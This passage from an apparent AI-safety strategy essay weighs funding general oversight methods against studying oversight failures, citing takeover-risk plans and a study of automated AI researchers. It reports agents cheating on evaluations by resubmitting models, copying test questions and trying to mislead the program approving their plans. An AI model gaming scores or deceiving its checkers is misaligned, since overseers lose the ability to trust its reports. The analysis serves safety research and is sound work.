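The best split changes gradually as the chance changes, with no jump at 54%. If the chance is between 20% and 80%, a laboratory that divides its effort evenly loses at most 6% of the value it could have had. A laboratory that plans for an 80% chance when the true figure is 20% loses about 12%. People who disagree about the timing may therefore still be able to agree on a budget.

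### Which assumptions drive the result

The invented values matter as much as the probability. The table below changes one value at a time and shows the best share at a 50% chance of staggered failure.

| Change to the example | Best share for general work | Chance of staggering above which failure study alone is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 54% |
| Lessons from the first failure transfer poorly (80 becomes 40) | 80% | Never |
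| General methods work half as well in a simultaneous failure (40 becomes 20) | 40% | 33% |
| Failure study still helps somewhat in a simultaneous failure (5 becomes 20) | 45% | 40% |
| General methods work better in a staggered failure (50 becomes 70) | 63% | 78% |

The 80 for failure study has the largest effect and is the least certain, because it depends on four conditions: somebody has to notice the first failure, oversight of the critical domain has to fail later, the lessons have to apply there, and the laboratory needs time to use them. Suppose complete success would be worth 200 and the four conditions are independent. If each has an 80% chance of holding, failure study is worth 82 on average. If each has a 60% chance, it is worth only 26.

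*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* similarly criticizes Google's April 2025 safety plan. The plan depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any of them is false. Even if the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight hold would be only 43%. Plans that can succeed in several ways are less fragile.

The faster returns diminish, the less the best split of the budget depends on the odds. If value grew with the money raised to the power of 0.8, returns would diminish more slowly, and the best shares for general work at a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of staggering would be 98%, 57% and 18%. If value grew with the logarithm of the money, the shares would be 68%, 51% and 42%, and a planner could worry much less about the timing.

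The example also assumes that the laboratory controls all spending on the problem. A single funder has to consider how others divide their money. If all funders together already put 80% into general work when the best share is 53%, the next dollar is worth nearly twice as much in failure study. Other funders may then move their money in response, which makes the best choice harder to calculate.

### What to start now and what to hold back

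*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a broader version of this question. It starts from what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on a specific problem may learn that it was the wrong one, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

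Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and people can use skills for longer if they learn them early. Funds and the number of supporters can also grow over time. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended about a decade of work on direction, skills and growth, followed by decades with more research on specific risks.

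This supports spending early on things any field could use, such as software for planting errors or people who know how to run the tests. It is a weaker argument against starting direct research now, because Ord was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the decade he had in mind ended in 2024.

He also gave serial depth as a reason to start some research early. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. An oversight method also has to be developed in stages, as researchers design it, test it on people, find its faults and redesign it. Ord was least certain about this factor, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. But two years is longer than the longest warning estimated earlier from rates of AI progress, which was 16 months. Any method that needs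 two years of successive stages therefore has to be under way before the first failure, even if failures are staggered.

#### What early knowledge of the timing is worth

In the example, a laboratory that knew failures would be staggered would put 28% of its budget into general work and get a value of 94.3. If it knew failures would be simultaneous, it would put 98% into general work and get 40.3. With a 50% chance of each, a laboratory that knew the timing in advance would get 67.3 on average, compared with 61.9 for the best split without that knowledge. It could spend up to about 15% of its budget on a perfect test of the timing and still break even, but real tests are imperfect and therefore worth less.

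Holding back part of the budget can secure much of this gain. Suppose the laboratory spends half its budget now and keeps the other half until tests show which case it faces. Its best plan is to put about 80% of the first half into general work. It then spends all of the second half on failure study if failures are staggered, or on general work if they are simultaneous. The average value is 66.6, almost as high as if the laboratory had known the case from the start.

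The reserve is useful only if the laboratory learns the answer in time to spend it. If a simultaneous failure always arrives before the laboratory can spend the second half, the average value falls to 60.2, which is worse than spending everything at once. In this example, the reserve is worth holding if the tests have at least a one in four chance of revealing a simultaneous failure early enough. The laboratory also can't immediately hire people who know how to use the money, so it might do better to keep some experienced staff free to change projects than to keep the same sum in a bank.

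Reserves can also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now, and it names the FTX Foundation as one important funder. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation collapsed in November 2022.

### Why the case with less time may deserve more weight

Ord's argument mostly favours delaying direct research, but Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, found a reason to do more of it early. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. An extra year of work therefore adds most to that chance if the problem arrives soon, because less work will have been done in total.

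Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for human-level AI within 20 years (S) with preparing for it 20 to 70 years ahead (L). The value of extra work on S, divided by the value of extra work on L, is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done before they need a solution. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the three ratios. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the early scenario was much less likely.

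In a second model, which assumed that work done today attracts more work later, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Only five to eight people supplied each estimate. Their answers for r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30, so using a different person's figures could reverse the conclusion.

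The same reasoning can extend to oversight, although Cotton-Barratt didn't apply it there. A documented failure in software would probably bring new researchers and money into the field before oversight failed in the critical domain. If oversight failed in every domain at once, only work already done would help. Suppose staggered failure is twice as likely as simultaneous failure, but leads people to do five times as much work before the critical domain fails. If today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra unit of work aimed at simultaneous failure is worth 2.5 times as much as one aimed at staggered failure. This advantage shrinks if early work attracts later work, because only staggered failure leaves time for the later work.

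Some organisations may have made this adjustment already. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for AI that transforms the world. He thinks governments and universities should hedge more against an early date, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date instead of just hedging against it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

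Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. The same calculation applies to projects that help only if failures are staggered. If the chance of a simultaneous failure is 50%, such a project keeps half its expected value, and it remains the best choice if it was more than twice as valuable as the alternatives before this discount.

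### How much time a developer can spare

People need time to act on a warning, and competition may not leave them any. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will there is and how much time it allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
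| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company, by using its lead over competitors | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost nobody; a small team inside a company does what it can | Minimal |

*The current bottleneck is political will* reports Greenblatt's tentative estimate that the risk of an AI takeover falls from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses about a different danger, but they suggest the time available could matter more than how a fixed research budget is split.

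The value of each kind of work depends on which of Greenblatt's plans applies, though the plans don't distinguish between staggered and simultaneous failure. Under Plan D, even a 16-month warning may achieve little, because the company won't slow down to use it. Greenblatt pictures roughly ten people in each company under this plan, too few to study a failure in software and rebuild the review of safety research at the same time. They would need methods that are already finished and take little effort to use. Studying failures is worth far more under Plan A. Even a simultaneous failure might be survivable if people noticed it, because governments could pause development while experts worked out how to judge AI work again.

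Uneven progress makes staggered failure more likely, which is a reason for patience, but it can also be a reason to start early. Toner argues that if AI ability improves evenly, people could reasonably wait for better systems before trying hard to use them for safety research. If ability stays jagged, safety research might be one of the fields where AI lags, so people should push it forward now.

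This advice carries a risk that Toner doesn't discuss. The better AI becomes at safety research, the sooner laboratories will rely on it there, and the sooner their reviewers may become unable to follow its work. Pushing for this progress could make safety research one of the first domains where oversight fails, which would remove the warning that earlier failures in other domains could have given. It would be safer to concentrate on AI that helps people check safety research, such as tools that find errors in experiments, than on AI that produces more of it.

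### Whether AI research labour removes the problem

If AI systems could do the research, a laboratory might study every field at once instead of choosing among them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a small version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

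For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five sets of test questions. The agents could see one another's results and try again. Their score was the share of the original model's shortfall from a perfect result that their method removed. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

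The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, and had up to eight hours to develop them. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

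Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents, unlike the researchers, could revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The methods may also have weakened the models' general abilities. In the check for this, the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but Chen and colleagues had too few test questions to rule out chance.

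The study is good evidence that AI labour can shorten the response time for several known problems at once. But every one of those problems came with tests that measured progress, and on a fuzzy task the agents would have no such measure to work towards. Researchers at Anthropic similarly wrote, in work on automated research, that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

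Some faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, so they can't be tested in half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated safety research will improve more slowly than AI capabilities.

#### Who checks the AI researchers

AI agents that do research need oversight too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the test questions in its training data or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and the checker may have had the same blind spots.

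People find it hard to check the records themselves. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with mistaken impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and they often raised the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

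Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as agents take over more of the work. At first, people would choose the research questions and combine the evidence themselves. Later, agents would invent the concepts and write the overall safety assessment, while people judged the results as a funding body judges the output of a grant. An assessment might then rest on concepts that no reviewer understands.

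Human checking limits how much AI can speed up research. If people spend a fifth of a project's time on checking and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 3.6 times as fast. If the laboratory produces results ten times as fast anyway, its reviewers have a tenth of the time to check each one.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the reviewing load by having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons. To score them, another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Human reviewers would have much less to read, but any error that runs through the whole original collection would carry over to the new studies.

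Carlsmith proposes using AI labour first on experiments that people can still check, and choosing experiments that improve oversight. The results could help people judge the harder conceptual work. Laboratories could also hand over only some of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes arrangements in which AI systems take over certain hard-to-check fields while people keep others, such as strategy. This division is useful if oversight fails at different times in different fields, because people can keep the fields they still judge well, but there may be no such fields left if it fails in all of them at once.

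AI labour therefore makes both general work and failure study cheaper, but both are then limited by the time of people who can tell whether the results are right. Redwood Research warns that when nobody can evaluate this work well, both people and AI systems may put their effort in the wrong places. A laboratory that let agents divide its research budget would be relying on AI judgement it might not be able to check, which is the problem the research is meant to solve.

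### Whether general methods need real failures

There is a case for putting nearly all research effort into general methods, because they help whether oversight fails in every domain at once or in one after another, in any order. If oversight fails first in the critical domain, studying failures comes too late to help there, but a general method finished beforehand might still work. Even if oversight fails first in software, the lessons may not transfer to safety research. A general method would also save each later field from starting again if the failures are staggered.

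The main objection is that people may be unable to develop such methods without real failures to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through, although there was no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If they had had only their own judgement to go on, they might have kept it for much longer, and researchers who design oversight methods without seeing them fail are in a similar position.

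The problem also affects attempts to train AI systems for work that people can't judge. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it becomes good at designing new ones. To find out whether this worked, somebody has to judge the new tests, which people couldn't do in the first place.

A plan that Anthropic published relies even more directly on visible failures. Developers audit a model in many ways during training. If they see signs of bad behaviour, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. The plan can work for any bad behaviour that an audit can detect, but after a silent failure the developers would see no reason to go back.

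The objection is convincing for methods that nobody has tested, but researchers can test a method before oversight collapses. They can make oversight fail artificially, and software and mathematics already supply real errors that reviewers missed. A result from Chen and colleagues suggests that these tests need to be varied. When their agents worked to improve the score on only one set of test questions, the resulting method didn't generalise, but it did when they used several sets from different sources. That result concerns the training of small models, but an oversight method developed on one kind of failure could easily have the same weakness.

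Researchers should therefore start doing some work on failures now, as part of general research, even if planners think oversight is likely to fail in all domains at once. They could develop a method using errors from software and mathematics, then try it unchanged on legal work while lawyers can still tell whether it helped.
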